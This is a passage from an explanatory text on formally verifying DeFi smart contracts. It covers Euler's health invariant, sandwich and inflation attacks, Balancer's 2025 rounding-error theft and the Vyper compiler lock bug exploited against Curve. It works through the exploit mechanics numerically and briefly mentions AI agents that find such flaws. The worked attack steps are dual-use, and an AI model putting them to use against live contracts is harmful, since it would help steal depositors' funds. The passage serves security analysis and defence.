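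Before the donation in the theft, the account had 420 million of collateral and 390 million of debt. With a weight of 0.95, the collateral counted as 0.95 × 420 = 399 million, which was more than the debt. After the donation, it counted as only 0.95 × 318 = 302 million, which was less. (Euler's own formula has a further adjustment, so its score of 0.75 is slightly below 302/390.) A prover that checks every function would therefore have rejected `donateToReserves`. The rule's author doesn't have to mention donations, discounts or flash loans, or imagine how anyone could profit from an unhealthy account. A new account is healthy because it has no debt. If every call keeps healthy accounts healthy, nobody can deliberately make an account unhealthy while prices are constant, so the attacker's other account has nothing to liquidate.

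Whether the invariant would have prevented the theft depends on its exact wording. *Securing Euler* describes it differently, as the rule that a user's health should not change unless their balances or the prices of their assets do. Read literally, this would have allowed the theft, because the donation changed the attacker's balance. *Harnessing SMT Solvers for Formally Verifying DeFi Protocols*, by Sagiv, Hoenicke and colleagues, quotes a stronger description, that accounts "stay healthy under all conditions". The quoted description also claims that the proof would have prevented the earlier flaw, but only the stronger rule supports that claim.

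The second version also makes an operation harder to define. A user can bundle several calls and break the limits temporarily, as long as the account is healthy at the end, so the rule has to apply to the whole bundle. The collateral for a loan sits in other contracts that the lending contract accepts (Glowinski, de Graaf and colleagues, in *Euler Vault Kit*), so the proof depends on how those contracts behave. It also depends on the oracle. The February 18 attack on bZx would not have broken the rule, because the attacker moved the price before taking the loan, and the account was healthy at the new price.

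### Gains at other people's expense

People on an exchange gain at each other's expense all the time without doing anything wrong, so proving that no user can do this is not a realistic goal. For example, somebody who buys ether before its price rises gains what the seller would have earned by waiting. Qin and colleagues suggest two marks of a malicious flash loan: the borrower profits from a distortion they created in the same transaction, and other people lose money as a result.

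Provers can handle narrower rules. Sagiv and colleagues list two for exchanges: nobody can get tokens without paying any, and nobody can profit by trading and immediately trading back. The second follows from the formula x × y = k, where x and y are the pool's holdings of the two tokens and k is constant. A trader who pays in a of the first token receives b = y − k / (x + a) of the second. Paying b back in restores the second holding to y, so the first must return to k / y = x, and the trader gets back a. With fees, the trader gets less. Rounding in the trader's favour can break the rule, and thieves exploited such rounding to rob Balancer.

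Proving this for real code is much harder than working through the algebra. One of Uniswap's functions turns a step number into the square root of a price using many multiplications of 256-bit numbers, which are too hard for solvers to reason about. Sagiv and colleagues replaced the function with a summary that says only that larger inputs give larger outputs and that a matching function reverses it. They prove such facts about the real code separately. With the summary, one rule that had timed out took 36 minutes to check.

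The rule also assumes that nobody trades in between. For example, Alice might be about to spend 20,000 dollar tokens on ether in the pool from the first section, which holds 100 ether and 200,000 tokens. An attacker who sees her pending transaction can buy ether before her trade and sell it afterwards, which traders call a sandwich attack.

| Trade | Result | Pool afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker spends 20,000 tokens | Gets 9.09 ether | 90.91 ether, 220,000 tokens |
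| Alice spends 20,000 tokens | Gets 7.58 ether instead of 9.09 | 83.33 ether, 240,000 tokens |
| Attacker sells 9.09 ether | Gets 23,607 tokens | 92.42 ether, 216,393 tokens |

Ignoring fees, the attacker makes 3,607 tokens, and the pool's invariant holds throughout. Alice can protect herself by setting a minimum of 9 ether, below which her trade reverts.

Some rules about money are common enough that a program can write them. *An Automated Analyzer for Financial Security of Ethereum Smart Contracts* (2022) presents FASVERIF, which generates such rules for a contract and tries to prove that the contract follows them. It found 13 contracts with exploitable flaws, 10 of which other automated tools had missed.

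Whether moving a price is profitable depends partly on the market. Multiplying the ether price in the pool above by m takes 200,000 × (√m − 1) tokens, so quadrupling it takes 200,000. If the attacker trades back in the same transaction and the fee is 0.3%, they lose only about 600 tokens. If a lender uses the average price over the last half hour instead of the current price, the attacker has to keep the price high for many blocks, during which other people will sell ether into the pool. The attacker has then paid 200,000 tokens for ether worth 100,000. A proof that manipulation is unprofitable has to assume that these other traders exist and can get their transactions into a block. It also needs a limit on how much the lender could lose.

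### Contracts that are safe alone but not together

Babel, Daian and colleagues (2021), in *Clockwork Finance*, replace the question of whether an attack exists with the question of how much it could take. They define the extractable value of a state s for a player P as

EV(P, s) = the maximum, over all valid sequences of transactions, of P's balance afterwards minus P's balance in s.

"Clockwork Finance" models several protocols, including Uniswap and MakerDAO, in K, the language behind KEVM, and searches the models for profitable sequences of transactions without anyone having to program an attack strategy. It also uses extractable value, the most that such a sequence can earn, to define when a new contract is safe to add. A contract is ε-composable if adding it raises the extractable value to at most (1 + ε) times what it was.

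The lender from the first section, which reads its price from this pool, is an example. If the pool's price matches the market, an attacker can extract nothing from the pool alone, and the lender is safe as long as the price is correct. Together, the two contracts let an attacker take a flash loan of 200,000 tokens, quadruple the pool's price by buying ether with them, deposit that ether with the lender, borrow 300,000 tokens against it and repay the flash loan. This leaves the attacker with 100,000 tokens, so the extractable value rises from zero to at least that amount and the lender is not ε-composable for any ε.

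The ratio allows larger losses when the extractable value is already high. If attackers can take $10 million elsewhere on the blockchain, an ε of 1% permits a new contract that loses $100,000. Bartoletti, Marchesin and Zunino avoid this problem in *DeFi Composability as MEV Non-Interference* (2024) by looking only at the new contract's losses. They compare an attacker who can call every contract with one who can call only the new contract. If both can inflict the same maximum loss, the other contracts do not interfere. The lender fails this test because an attacker without access to the pool can't move the price. *A quantitative notion of economic security for smart contract compositions* (2025) extends the comparison to measure how much an attack on one component adds to the losses.

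Bartoletti and colleagues have also used the Lean proof checker. *Formalizing Automated Market Makers in the Lean 4 Theorem Prover* (2024), by Pusceddu and Bartoletti, proves which trade earns the most when a pool's price differs from the market's. *Certifying Optimal MEV Strategies with Lean* (2025), by Bartoletti, Marchesin and Zunino, proves that a sandwich attack is the best an attacker can do against a pending trade in its model. This puts an upper limit on the loss, which a search for attacks can't do. But like Tong's proof for WETH, these theorems cover a model and not the deployed bytecode.

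All these properties rest on assumptions about prices and about other contracts:

| Property | Prices | Other contracts |
|---|---|---|
| A healthy account stays healthy | The oracle is right, and prices don't change during the call | Collateral contracts report true balances and pay out |
| Trading back and forth makes no profit | None | Tokens transfer the full amount, and nobody trades in between |
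| Extractable value stays below a limit | A known price converts every token into one currency | The model includes every contract an attacker could use |
| Other contracts don't interfere | Tokens have fixed values that the attacker can't change | The model includes everything the new contract depends on |
| The Lean theorems about exchanges | Market prices outside the pool are fixed | The pool follows the model exactly, without rounding |

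Assumptions about other contracts are the hardest to keep true, because anyone can deploy a new contract and many existing ones are upgradeable. In July 2022, a researcher reported a flaw in how Sherlock had invested its staking pool through Euler. According to Euler Finance's *Read-Only Re-Entrancy Guards*, the attack relied on interactions between three protocols. Nobody lost money. But when an attacker emptied Euler eight months later, Angle, which issues a currency-pegged token, lost about $17 million it had deposited there, and its token lost its peg. A proof that Angle could always honour its token would have had to assume that Euler would return the deposits, and Euler's July 2022 upgrade had made that assumption unsafe.

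## Balancer's rounding error and what verification engagements find

Balancer is an exchange whose second version, v2, keeps the tokens of all its pools in one contract, the Vault. On November 3, 2025, attackers stole $121.1 million from some of these pools, according to Balancer's count, reported in AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*. Estimates are somewhat higher when they include forks, which are exchanges running copies of Balancer's code. Balancer and its helpers protected or recovered $45.7 million, but in September 2026 the head of Balancer Labs proposed winding the protocol down (Harrison, 2026, *DeFi stalwart Balancer mulls shutdown after $130M hack*).

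Certora had proved two properties of the robbed pools in 2022, and both held throughout the theft.

### Rounding in the wrong direction

The pools trade tokens of similar value, such as WETH and osETH. An osETH represents ether that earns rewards for helping to secure the network, so its value grows. By November 2025 it was worth about 1.058 ether. To price a trade, the pool multiplies the amount of osETH by this rate. The EVM calculates only with whole numbers, so one osETH is stored as 10¹⁸ units. The product must also be a whole number of units, and Balancer's code always rounded it down.

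The table shows amounts the attacker used in three pools, from Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025) at OpenZeppelin, BlockSec's *In-Depth Analysis* (2025) and CertiK. The last row applies the first rate to a larger amount.

| Rate | Units taken out | Exact product | Rounded down | Understated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.058 | 17 | 17.99 | 17 | 5.5% |
| 1.115 | 8 | 8.92 | 8 | 10.3% |
| 1.218 | 4 | 4.87 | 4 | 17.9% |
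| 1.058 | 17,000,000 | 17,988,250.95 | 17,988,250 | 0.000005% |

Rounding always removes less than one unit, so the loss matters only when the amount is tiny. In all three pools, the attacker used the largest number n for which n × (rate − 1) is below 1, so that rounding removed the entire markup. Anyone who knows the rate can calculate this number.

The error does the most damage when the pool is almost empty. Suppose a pool holds 18 units of osETH and 72 of WETH and follows the rule x × y = k from the first section. (Balancer's stable pools use a more complicated formula, but the error works in the same direction.) The 18 units count as 18 × 1.058, which rounds down to 19, so k is 19 × 72 = 1,368.

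| Step | osETH units | Counted as | WETH units | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 18 | 19 | 72 | 1,368 |
| Attacker takes 17 osETH and pays 612 WETH | 1 | 1 | 684 | 684 |
| Attacker returns the 17 osETH and gets 646 WETH | 18 | 19 | 38 | 722 |

The pool counts the 17 units as 17, so it calculates that 19 − 17 = 2 units of osETH remain and charges enough WETH to bring the WETH total to 1,368 / 2 = 684. But only one unit is left, and it counts as 1. The attacker has paid half the proper price because the pool used twice as much osETH in its calculation as actually remained. When the attacker returns the osETH, the pool uses the lower k and pays out 34 units more than the attacker put in.

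If the pool had rounded the 17.99 up to 18, one unit would have been left in the calculation as well. The attacker would have paid 1,296 WETH and got back 1,292. This works for all amounts. Let b be the pool's balance, a the amount taken out and r the rate, and write ⌊ ⌋ for rounding down and ⌈ ⌉ for rounding up:

```
⌊b × r⌋ − ⌈a × r⌉  ≤  b × r − a × r  =  (b − a) × r
```

The left side is the balance the formula leaves in the pool. It is a whole number, so it can't exceed ⌊(b − a) × r⌋, the pool's count of what is actually left. When a trader pays osETH in, the pool has to round the other way, since counting the payment too high would favour the trader. Balancer used one function for both directions. Its developers acknowledged this in a code comment and wrote that "the impact of this rounding is expected to be minimal".

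### From a few units to millions of dollars

A gain of 34 units is worth almost nothing, since one ether is 10¹⁸ units. The attacker profited by driving down the price of the pool's shares.

Depositors in a Balancer pool hold shares, and in the robbed pools anyone could trade these shares against the pool's other tokens. Balancer's `batchSwap` function carries out a list of trades and settles only the net amounts at the end. The attacker could therefore sell shares they didn't own, provided they bought them back within the same batch. This had the effect of a flash loan. In a simplified version, the pool has 1,000 shares and holds tokens worth 1,000 ether:

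| Step | Shares outstanding | Value of the pool | Value per share | Attacker's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0 |
| Sell 999 borrowed shares | 1 | 1 | 1 | 999 |
| Repeat the rounding swaps | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 999.9 |
| Buy back 999 shares | 1,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 900 |

The rounding swaps themselves earn only 0.9 ether, but they cut the share price to a tenth of what it was, and the attacker has 999 shares to buy back.

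The real pools became much emptier than this. In the pool CertiK traced, the attacker first reduced both balances to 100 billion units, a ten-millionth of a token. Another swap left 5 units of one token, and the next took out 4 of them. The attacker then traded back and started again. BlockSec describes 25 such rounds of three swaps in a transaction on the Arbitrum network. *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation* (Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) reports that a single Ethereum transaction took 6,586 WETH, 6,851 osETH and 4,259 wstETH (another token for staked ether) from two pools.

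That transaction only credited the attacker in the Vault's records, and the tokens left the Vault in a later one. Verichains' *Balancer Exploit* suggests that the attacker split the theft to avoid frontrunning bots, like the one that had taken the first $8.8 million from Euler's attacker. Copycats still followed on several networks.

### What the 2022 proofs covered

Certora worked on the pools from June to September 2022 and concluded that the code was correct "with respect to the formal rules" that it and Balancer had written, according to Certora's *Stable Pool* (2022). Two researchers also read the code. Certora's *Breaking Down the Balancer Hack* (2025), published three days after the theft, names the two main properties:

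- The users' share balances never add up to more than the total supply of shares.
- Nobody can create new shares without a corresponding increase in the pool's assets.

The rule about supply held because the attacker never forged a share. They had borrowed everything they sold, and they later returned it. The rule about new shares also held, even if "corresponding" means "in proportion", because the shares outstanding and the value of the pool both grow a thousandfold in the last step of the simplified version. The damage happens one step earlier, in swaps between two ordinary tokens, which don't change the number of shares. Neither rule restricts the price of such a swap.

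Certora names two other properties that would have caught the flaw. One is the round-trip rule from the previous section, that nobody can profit by trading and immediately trading back. In the pool with 18 units of osETH, the attacker paid 612 WETH and got back 646, which breaks the rule. With the correct rounding, the trader loses 4 units and the rule holds.

The other property is that no operation reduces the value of a share. The same pool violates this property after the first swap. Value per share is proportional to √k when the number of shares is fixed, so the fall in k from 1,368 to 684 cut each share's value by 29%. With the correct rounding, k stays at 1,368 and then rises to 1,444.

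The share-value rule is the stronger of the two. If a pool trades osETH at a fixed 1.058 WETH and always rounds down, a trader who buys 17 units pays 17 and gets 17 back for selling them, so buying any amount and selling it straight back makes no profit. But a trader who buys 17 units ten times pays 170, and can then sell all 170 units at once for 179. Certora writes that the round-trip rule prevents gains from any combination of swaps, which isn't true if the prover checks just one swap and its reverse. The first purchase already breaks the share-value rule, because the pool gives up osETH worth 17.99 for 17.

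Writing either rule down in 2022 might not have been enough. Certora had replaced the functions of StableMath, the library containing the pools' formula, with simplified descriptions, and now says that this can hide small rounding errors. But the rounding that the attacker exploited happens before the formula is applied. The example above uses a different formula and still shows the flaw, so a proof with a simplified formula could have exposed it too, as long as it kept the real scaling and rounding. A prover would also have covered a pool with only 18 units, which a tester might dismiss as unrealistic.

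### How auditors had rated rounding

The flaw entered the code after the first audits. Balancer's original pools multiplied amounts only to adjust for tokens with different numbers of decimals. The factors were whole numbers, such as 10¹², so there was nothing to round. Between July and September 2021, Balancer's developers introduced pools that also multiplied by an exchange rate. Brener and colleagues point out that the code already contained a warning, a comment that there was no rounding error unless somebody overrode the scaling function. OpenZeppelin's two audits didn't cover the pools that overrode it.

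Trail of Bits came closer. In April 2021 its fuzzer, Echidna, found similar rounding errors in Balancer, and the company's report included a guide to choosing the rounding direction. In October 2021 the company reported a problem with how one of the new pool types used StableMath, but gave it "undetermined severity" because it couldn't determine whether the problem was exploitable. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* says the 2025 attackers used the same vulnerability. When the company reviewed the pools that were later robbed, in September 2022, StableMath was outside the agreed scope.

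According to Trail of Bits, the industry didn't regard arithmetic as a major risk in 2021, when the largest thefts came from stolen keys and missing access checks. Trail of Bits rated Balancer's handling of arithmetic in these pools "Moderate" at the time, but would now rate code without a comprehensive rounding strategy "Weak". OpenZeppelin's *balancer contracts audit*, an older review of Balancer's first version, reported that rounding didn't always favour the pool, but listed this as only low severity.

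By 2023 there was less excuse for missing rounding errors. BlockSec's *Tiny Rounding Down, Big Fund Losses* (2023) reports that thieves exploited a different one in Balancer's pools that August, taking about $1 million, and a further $1.1 million from a fork. Immunefi's *Balancer Rounding Error Bugfix Review* describes another that a bounty hunter reported.

To rate a flaw as severe, an auditor normally has to see how somebody could profit from it. That is difficult with rounding errors. Profiting from Balancer's required borrowed shares, an almost empty pool and dozens of repetitions. An attempt to prove the share-value rule would have failed on a single swap, even if nobody could think of an attack.

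Nobody could have repaired the existing pools. According to Balancer's documentation, their code is immutable, and an update means deploying new pools and asking users to move. But developers can test immutable code against new rules at any time. Certora says it routinely proves rounding rules for other protocols. Checking Balancer's old pools against one of these rules before November 2025 could have given depositors a reason to leave.

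### Could an automated attacker have found it?

The source was public, and the comment pointed to the weak spot. BlockSec found that the attacker also automated the choice of swap amounts by deploying a contract that simulated each swap with code derived from Balancer's own library. If a simulated swap failed, the contract tried again with nine-tenths of the amount.

No AI agent detected this kind of flaw in the test by Peng and colleagues, but *An Effective and Cost-Efficient Agentic Framework for Ethereum Smart Contract Auditing* (2026) reports that its agent, Heimdallr, found the one in Balancer. Heimdallr combines a language model with the solver Z3. Given the code from before the theft, the model flagged the rounding, and Z3 showed that repeated swaps of 8 to 9 units would distort the pool's formula.

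This is weak evidence that Heimdallr would have found the flaw in time. The model's training had ended before the theft, but the agent could search the web for known vulnerabilities, and the test took place after security companies had published their analyses. The range of 8 to 9 units is also suspicious. It suits a rate of about 1.115, while other pools required 17 or 4, and it appears in the analysis by Barda and colleagues, which the paper cites. Still, the division of labour makes sense. The paper reports that language models struggled with the arithmetic, which a solver handles easily once somebody has identified where to look.

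### What other engagements report

Nearly all published information about verification engagements comes from the companies that sell them, and their clients usually pay for the reports. Failures such as Balancer's become public because money disappears. No comparable record exists of bugs that proofs missed but nobody has exploited.

A report from a verification company doesn't necessarily contain a proof. Of the 50 newest reports in Certora's index in autumn 2026, only 17 mention formal verification or the company's prover. The others describe manual reviews, security assessments or, in one case, fuzzing. None of the index's nine entries for Compound includes a proof, although Certora's prover had earlier found the flaw in how Compound recorded borrowers' collateral.

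The reports that do contain proofs usually cover selected parts of a protocol. Certora (2020) spent three months on the second version of Aave and examined four main contracts. It verified one library, which records users' settings, separately from the contracts that call it. For Aave's fourth version, Certora published separate reports on the central "Hub", the "Spokes" connected to it, and the libraries. Dividing a protocol this way keeps each problem small enough for a solver, but a proof about one part then depends on assumptions about how the others behave.

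The index gives one-line accounts of some of the problems found:

| Protocol | Period | Problems reported |
|---|---|---|
| Jito Restaking | August–September 2024 | High- and medium-severity issues, including mismatched token denominations, delayed vault updates, inaccurate fees and overflow risks |
| Kamino Lending | November 2024–February 2025 | A rounding error |
| Silo Vault | January–February 2025 | Possible loss of deposits through inflation attacks |
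| infiniFi | March–May 2025 | Disrupted redemptions, and rounding errors in the distribution of yield |

Certora credits formal verification with the Kamino finding and with revealing a flaw in infiniFi's redemptions. In most other cases, the same team also read the code by hand, so the reports don't show how much the proofs contributed. The index also lists Uniswap v4, which Certora examined for five weeks in 2024 using both formal verification and manual review, but it mentions no particular bug.

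Several of these problems involve rounding, and the one in Silo's vault shows why "always round in the protocol's favour" is too simple a rule. In an inflation attack, the attacker becomes the first depositor in a vault and owns its only share, worth 1 unit. Just before a second depositor puts in 10,000 units, the attacker donates 10,000 to the vault, so the share is worth 10,001. The second depositor should get 10,000 / 10,001 of a share, which the vault rounds down to zero. The attacker has spent 10,001 units on a share that is now worth 20,001.

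This rounding favours the vault, and the value of a share never falls, so neither that rule nor the one about round trips would exclude the theft. A developer would need a third rule, for example that anybody who deposits money can immediately withdraw almost all of it. Trail of Bits likewise warns that rounding in the protocol's favour doesn't cover everything that can happen over several operations.

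Balancer designed v3 with these problems in mind. Each calculation has an explicit rounding direction, and the pools no longer trade their own shares. Certora tried to prove the round-trip rule, but the full Vault was too complex for its prover, so Certora proved the rule for simplified pools and added tests. Certora says this doesn't exclude every exploit.

Certora's *Balancer V3* (2024) covers work done in August and September 2024, while the code was still changing. Three months later, Trail of Bits' *Balancer v3* (2024) reported 21 issues after a six-week review, including three ways to drain the Vault. Two of the three involved buffers, the feature that had replaced the pools whose shares could be traded. Balancer's developers may have written some of the faulty code after Certora had finished, but proving some properties still doesn't make a second review redundant.

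## The Vyper compiler bug that opened Curve's pools

The thefts described so far exploited mistakes that a careful reader could have found in the contracts' source code. On July 30, 2023, attackers robbed four pools on the exchange Curve whose source code had a correct lock against reentrancy. Curve's developers had written the pools in Vyper, a Python-like contract language, and three versions of its compiler had turned the lock into bytecode that didn't work.

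### Two functions, two locks

Vyper has a built-in lock. A developer adds it by writing `@nonreentrant` and a key above a function:

```
@nonreentrant("lock")
def add_liquidity(...)       # pay in tokens, receive shares

@nonreentrant("lock")
def remove_liquidity(...)    # give up shares, receive tokens
```

Functions with the same key should share one lock, so that none of them can start while another is running. The lock is a numbered slot in the contract's storage, which holds 1 while one of these functions is running and 0 otherwise. Chen's *Vyper hack timeline* shows the decompiled bytecode of one robbed pool, in which `add_liquidity` checks and sets slot 0 while `remove_liquidity` uses slot 2, so neither function checks the other's lock.

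This mattered because `remove_liquidity` sent ether, and so ran the recipient's code, before it finished updating the pool's records. Suppose a simplified pool holds only ether, and an attacker owns 100 of its 200 shares.

| Step | Slot 0 (`add`) | Slot 2 (`remove`) | Ether in the pool | All shares | Attacker's shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 | 100 |
| Attacker gives up 100 shares; the pool sends 100 ether | 0 | 1 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
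| Attacker's code pays the 100 ether back in through `add_liquidity` | 1 | 1 | 200 | 400 | 300 |
| Both calls finish; the pool deletes the 100 shares | 0 | 0 | 200 | 300 | 200 |

In the third line, the pool calculates the new shares as existing shares × deposit / ether, or 200 × 100 / 100 = 200. The attacker should get only 100, but the pool still counts the shares it has just paid out for. The attacker ends up with two-thirds of the pool, worth 133 ether, after depositing 100. If the functions had shared a lock, `add_liquidity` would have reverted because the lock was already held.

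The real thefts followed this pattern. In the first, the attacker deposited 40,000 ether and received 32,431 shares, then deposited the same amount during a withdrawal and received 82,182. Pools that used WETH instead of ether were safe because a WETH transfer doesn't run the recipient's code.

### How the lock broke

The Vyper developers' post-mortem traces the fault to a series of changes in how the compiler assigns storage slots. Early versions put the locks far away from a contract's other data. Version 0.2.9 moved them to the first free slots after the variables, which made the bytecode slightly shorter. After further changes, two parts of the compiler calculated the positions separately and could get different results. Someone upgrading the code of Yearn, an investment protocol, to version 0.2.14 noticed that its lock tests failed. One lock occupied the same slot as the management fee.

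Version 0.2.15, from July 2021, was meant to fix this. It put the locks first and moved the whole calculation into one place:

```
slot = 0
for each function that has a lock:
    put its lock in this slot
    slot = slot + 1
```

Vyper has keys only so that one lock can protect several functions. The old code had checked whether a function's key already had a slot. The new code left out that check, so every function got its own lock. A function still couldn't call itself, and the compiler's tests passed because none of them had one locked function call another with the same key.

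The compiler can also print a list of the slots it has assigned, but this list made the fault look harmless. It had one entry per key, and each new lock overwrote the previous entry, so the extra locks appeared as unused gaps. A developer who removed the gaps described them as "not a semantic bug but an optimization bug". A second change added the missing test, and version 0.3.1 included both changes when it came out on November 30, 2021.

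By then, the fault had been in the compiler for four months, in versions 0.2.15, 0.2.16 and 0.3.0. Nobody realised what it meant for contracts already in use, so nobody warned their owners, and Curve's pools kept their broken locks for another 20 months.

### The thefts and the failed rescue

Each pool traded ether against one other token. Three of these tokens track the price of ether, and CRV is Curve's own.

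| Pool | Time (UTC) | Value taken |
|---|---|---|
| pETH | 13:10 | $11 million |
| msETH | 14:50 | $3.4 million |
| alETH | 15:34 | $22.6 million |
| CRV | 19:08 and 22:00 | $24.7 million |

Chen, who works for the security firm OtterSec, was part of a group that tried to save the remaining money. The group found the two lock slots within two hours of the first theft and soon knew that the CRV pool was vulnerable too. To rescue its money, they had to write an exploit and use it before a thief did. As rumours spread, they decided to disclose the affected compiler versions, which Vyper's developers announced at 16:44. At 19:08, five minutes after a second member of the group had shared a working exploit, someone took most of the pool's money. Someone else took the remaining 2,880 ether at 22:00, ten minutes after the group had an exploit ready to rescue it, and later returned the ether. Chen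 thinks the early disclosure hurt the rescue, and that another half hour could have saved $18 million.

The losses in the table add up to about $62 million, close to the $61 million in DL News' *Curve DAO agrees to $44m compensation for July hack victims*, while the security company PeckShield counted about $73.5 million. About 73% of PeckShield's total had been returned by August 7, according to CoinDesk (2023). Bot owners and people who said they had taken the money to protect it returned some of it. In December, *Proposal to Recompensate LPs Affected by Curve Pool Exploit* still put the shortfall at about 10,500 ether and 34.7 million CRV, including rewards that depositors had missed. CRV holders voted to cover it with 71.8 million CRV, then worth $44 million, from a community fund, paid out over a year.

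An automated attacker could have found the flaw at any time in those two years. The bytecode, the compiler's fix and the new test were all public. A short program could have listed every Vyper contract whose functions check different lock slots, although some contracts use two keys on purpose. An AI agent that only read the source would have seen a correct lock and might have missed the flaw. But agents such as A1 run their exploits against the real bytecode, where an exploit of this flaw would have worked.

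Agents can also look for flaws in the compiler, and one such flaw can let a thief exploit many contracts at once. *Claude Found a Seven-Year Bug in the Rust Compiler* (Faisal, 2026) describes how Anthropic asked Claude to prove a basic safety guarantee of Rust, another programming language. Where the proof failed, there was often a bug, including one that had been in the compiler for more than seven years.

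### What a proof assumes about the compiler

A proof about source code shows that every execution the source allows has some property. To conclude that the deployed contract has it too, one needs a second fact:

```
every execution of the bytecode is an execution that the source allows
```

Curve's compiled code did not behave as its source specified. Someone could have proved from the source that no operation reduces the value of a share, the rule that would have exposed Balancer's rounding error, because in the source a deposit made during a withdrawal always reverts. The proof would have been correct for the source, but it would not have applied to the compiled code on the blockchain.

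A proof about the bytecode doesn't depend on the compiler being correct, but it is harder to write and read because variables have become numbered slots and functions have become jumps between instructions. Someone reading the theorem has to know that slot 2 is a lock, and the compiler's own list of slots was misleading about this.

The proof also needs a rule that the fault breaks. One could prove from the faulty bytecode that `remove_liquidity` pays the right amount and deletes the right number of shares, if the prover assumes that the recipient of the ether doesn't call back. The share-value rule would have failed, but only if the prover allowed callbacks. The most direct rule concerns the lock itself:

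```
if the lock of remove_liquidity is closed, add_liquidity reverts
```

A solver would immediately find the counterexample, with slot 2 at 1 and slot 0 at 0. The rule doesn't involve prices or shares, so it avoids the multiplications that slow solvers down. But few people would think to prove that a language's built-in lock works.

Publishing the source doesn't help, because the explorer recompiles it with the same compiler version and reproduces the fault. A dishonest developer could use such a fault to hide a trap. HackerNoon's *Exploiting a Solidity Optimizer Bug That Removes Storage Writes* builds a vault around a 2022 bug that made the Solidity compiler delete some instructions that store data. The source appears to cap the withdrawal fee at 3%, but the compiled contract never stores the cap, so the owner can later raise the fee to 100% and keep everything. The example is contrived,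 as its author admits, but a reader of the source could not see the trap.

### How common compiler faults are

The developers of Solidity publish a list of known bugs that could affect a contract's security. The copy in Etherscan's *Solidity Bug Info*, which runs to July 2026, contains 58 bugs, 39 of them rated "low" or "very low" and only two "high". Most occur only with an unusual combination of features. In December 2025, the developers fixed a bug that had been in the compiler since version 0.1.0, but it occurs only when an array runs past the last of a contract's 2²⁵⁶ storage slots. They consider it unlikely to affect any real contract (Solidity, 2025).

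The first of the two serious bugs, from 2016, let a write to one variable overwrite another in the same slot. The second, from February 2026, is almost the reverse of Vyper's. Contracts have permanent storage and transient storage, which the network erases after each transaction. The compiler generates a routine for clearing each, but it gave both routines the same name, so one replaced the other. Code written to clear a temporary value could instead set the contract owner's address to zero, and a spending permission could stay in place after the user had revoked it. The bug was in versions 0.8.28 to 0.8.33, but only in a compilation mode that developers have to switch on. The Solidity team found three affected contracts across all the networks that run the EVM, and warned their developers.

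A list of known bugs can't show how many remain. *Towards Understanding the Bugs in Solidity Compiler* (2024) analyses 533 bugs, far more than the official list contains. Many compiler bugs put no money at risk because they crash the compiler, which then produces no contract. Vyper had a second locking bug. Before version 0.3.0, a contract's default function, which handles calls that match no other function, got no lock even if the source code specified one. According to OSV's *CVE-2024-32648* (2024), nobody found a vulnerable contract in use.

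A contract is much more likely to have a flaw in its own code than one introduced by the compiler. Compiler flaws are dangerous because auditors rarely look for them, and because a flaw in a common feature such as a lock can affect many contracts.

### Testing and proving compilers

Chen disagrees with people who concluded from the thefts that compilers need formal verification, and points out that a simple test would have caught the bug. The test that Vyper's developers added in 2021 is only a few lines long, but for years nobody had thought to write it.

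Differential fuzzing can find bugs that nobody thought to test for. The fuzzer generates random programs, compiles each in several ways, runs the results on the same inputs and looks for differences. *Finding and Understanding Miscompilation Bugs in the Solidity Compiler* reports that *SolSmith*, a fuzzer of this kind for Solidity, took just over three years to find 25 bugs that produced wrong bytecode, some of which had gone unnoticed for years. To find Vyper's bug, a fuzzer would have had to generate two functions with the same key and an outside contract that, when called by one, calls the other. It would also have needed a correct result to compare with, and switching optimizations on and off wouldn't have produced one, because the compiler assigned the slots wrongly either way.

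Analysing bytecode also exposes compiler bugs. Solidity's *All security alert posts* credits five of the bugs reported between 2020 and 2022 to John Toman of Certora. Certora's prover analyses bytecode, which probably helped.

Another approach is to check each compilation separately. A tool runs two versions of a contract on the same unknown inputs and uses a solver to check whether their results can ever differ. If they can't, compiler bugs that affect other programs don't matter. The tool hevm can compare two pieces of bytecode this way, for example with and without optimization. Like differential fuzzing, this misses a mistake that both versions share. Comparing the bytecode with the source avoids that problem, but requires an exact mathematical definition of the source language. Loops and multiplications cause the same difficulties as in other proofs.

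A verified compiler has a machine-checked proof that compilation preserves the meaning of every program it accepts. CompCert, a verified compiler for C, has shown that such a proof is possible for a realistic compiler. A similar proof for Vyper would have failed at the slot calculation if the language definition had included the rule that functions with the same key exclude each other. Without that rule, the proof could have succeeded despite the bug.

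Much of the work on the main contract languages is still on defining them formally. After the thefts, Vyper's developers announced that they would write a specification of the language to support formal verification. They also planned audits and bug bounties for old compiler versions, since contracts built with those versions still hold money. For Solidity, Thornton and Marmsoler (2026), in *Type safety for Isabelle/Solidity*, proved that a program never leaves data of the wrong type in a contract's storage. They believe this is the first such proof for Solidity. The proof applies to a formal definition of the language, and the compiler developers use could still depart from that definition.

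Building a contract language inside a proof checker such as Lean lets developers write the contract, its specification and the compiler's proof in one system. How much this protects a contract depends on which compilation steps the proof covers. If the verified part produces Yul, the Solidity compiler's intermediate language, unverified Solidity code still translates the Yul into bytecode, and several bugs on the official list were in that step. The bytecode in leonardoalt's WETH experiment never went through a compiler, but writing bytecode directly is much harder for a contract the size of a Curve pool.

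Proof checkers also have bugs. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem in mathematics. The proof was invalid, but Lean accepted it. de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that it exploited a missing check in Lean's kernel, the small program that verifies every proof. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after receiving the report. The main independent checker for Lean proofs did include that check, but a week-old version of it also accepted the false proof because of an unrelated bug.

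## The Cetus theft and languages designed for verification

Vyper's developers added a lock to a language that otherwise permits reentrancy. The designers of Move, Scilla and Plutus instead changed how contracts hold assets or communicate, so that programmers can't make certain mistakes and the remaining code is easier to prove correct. Engineers at Meta created Move for Diem, a blockchain the company later abandoned. The blockchains Sui and Aptos now use Move, Zilliqa uses Scilla, and Cardano uses Plutus. In May 2025 an attacker took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on Sui whose contracts were written in Move.

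### Coins that a program can't copy

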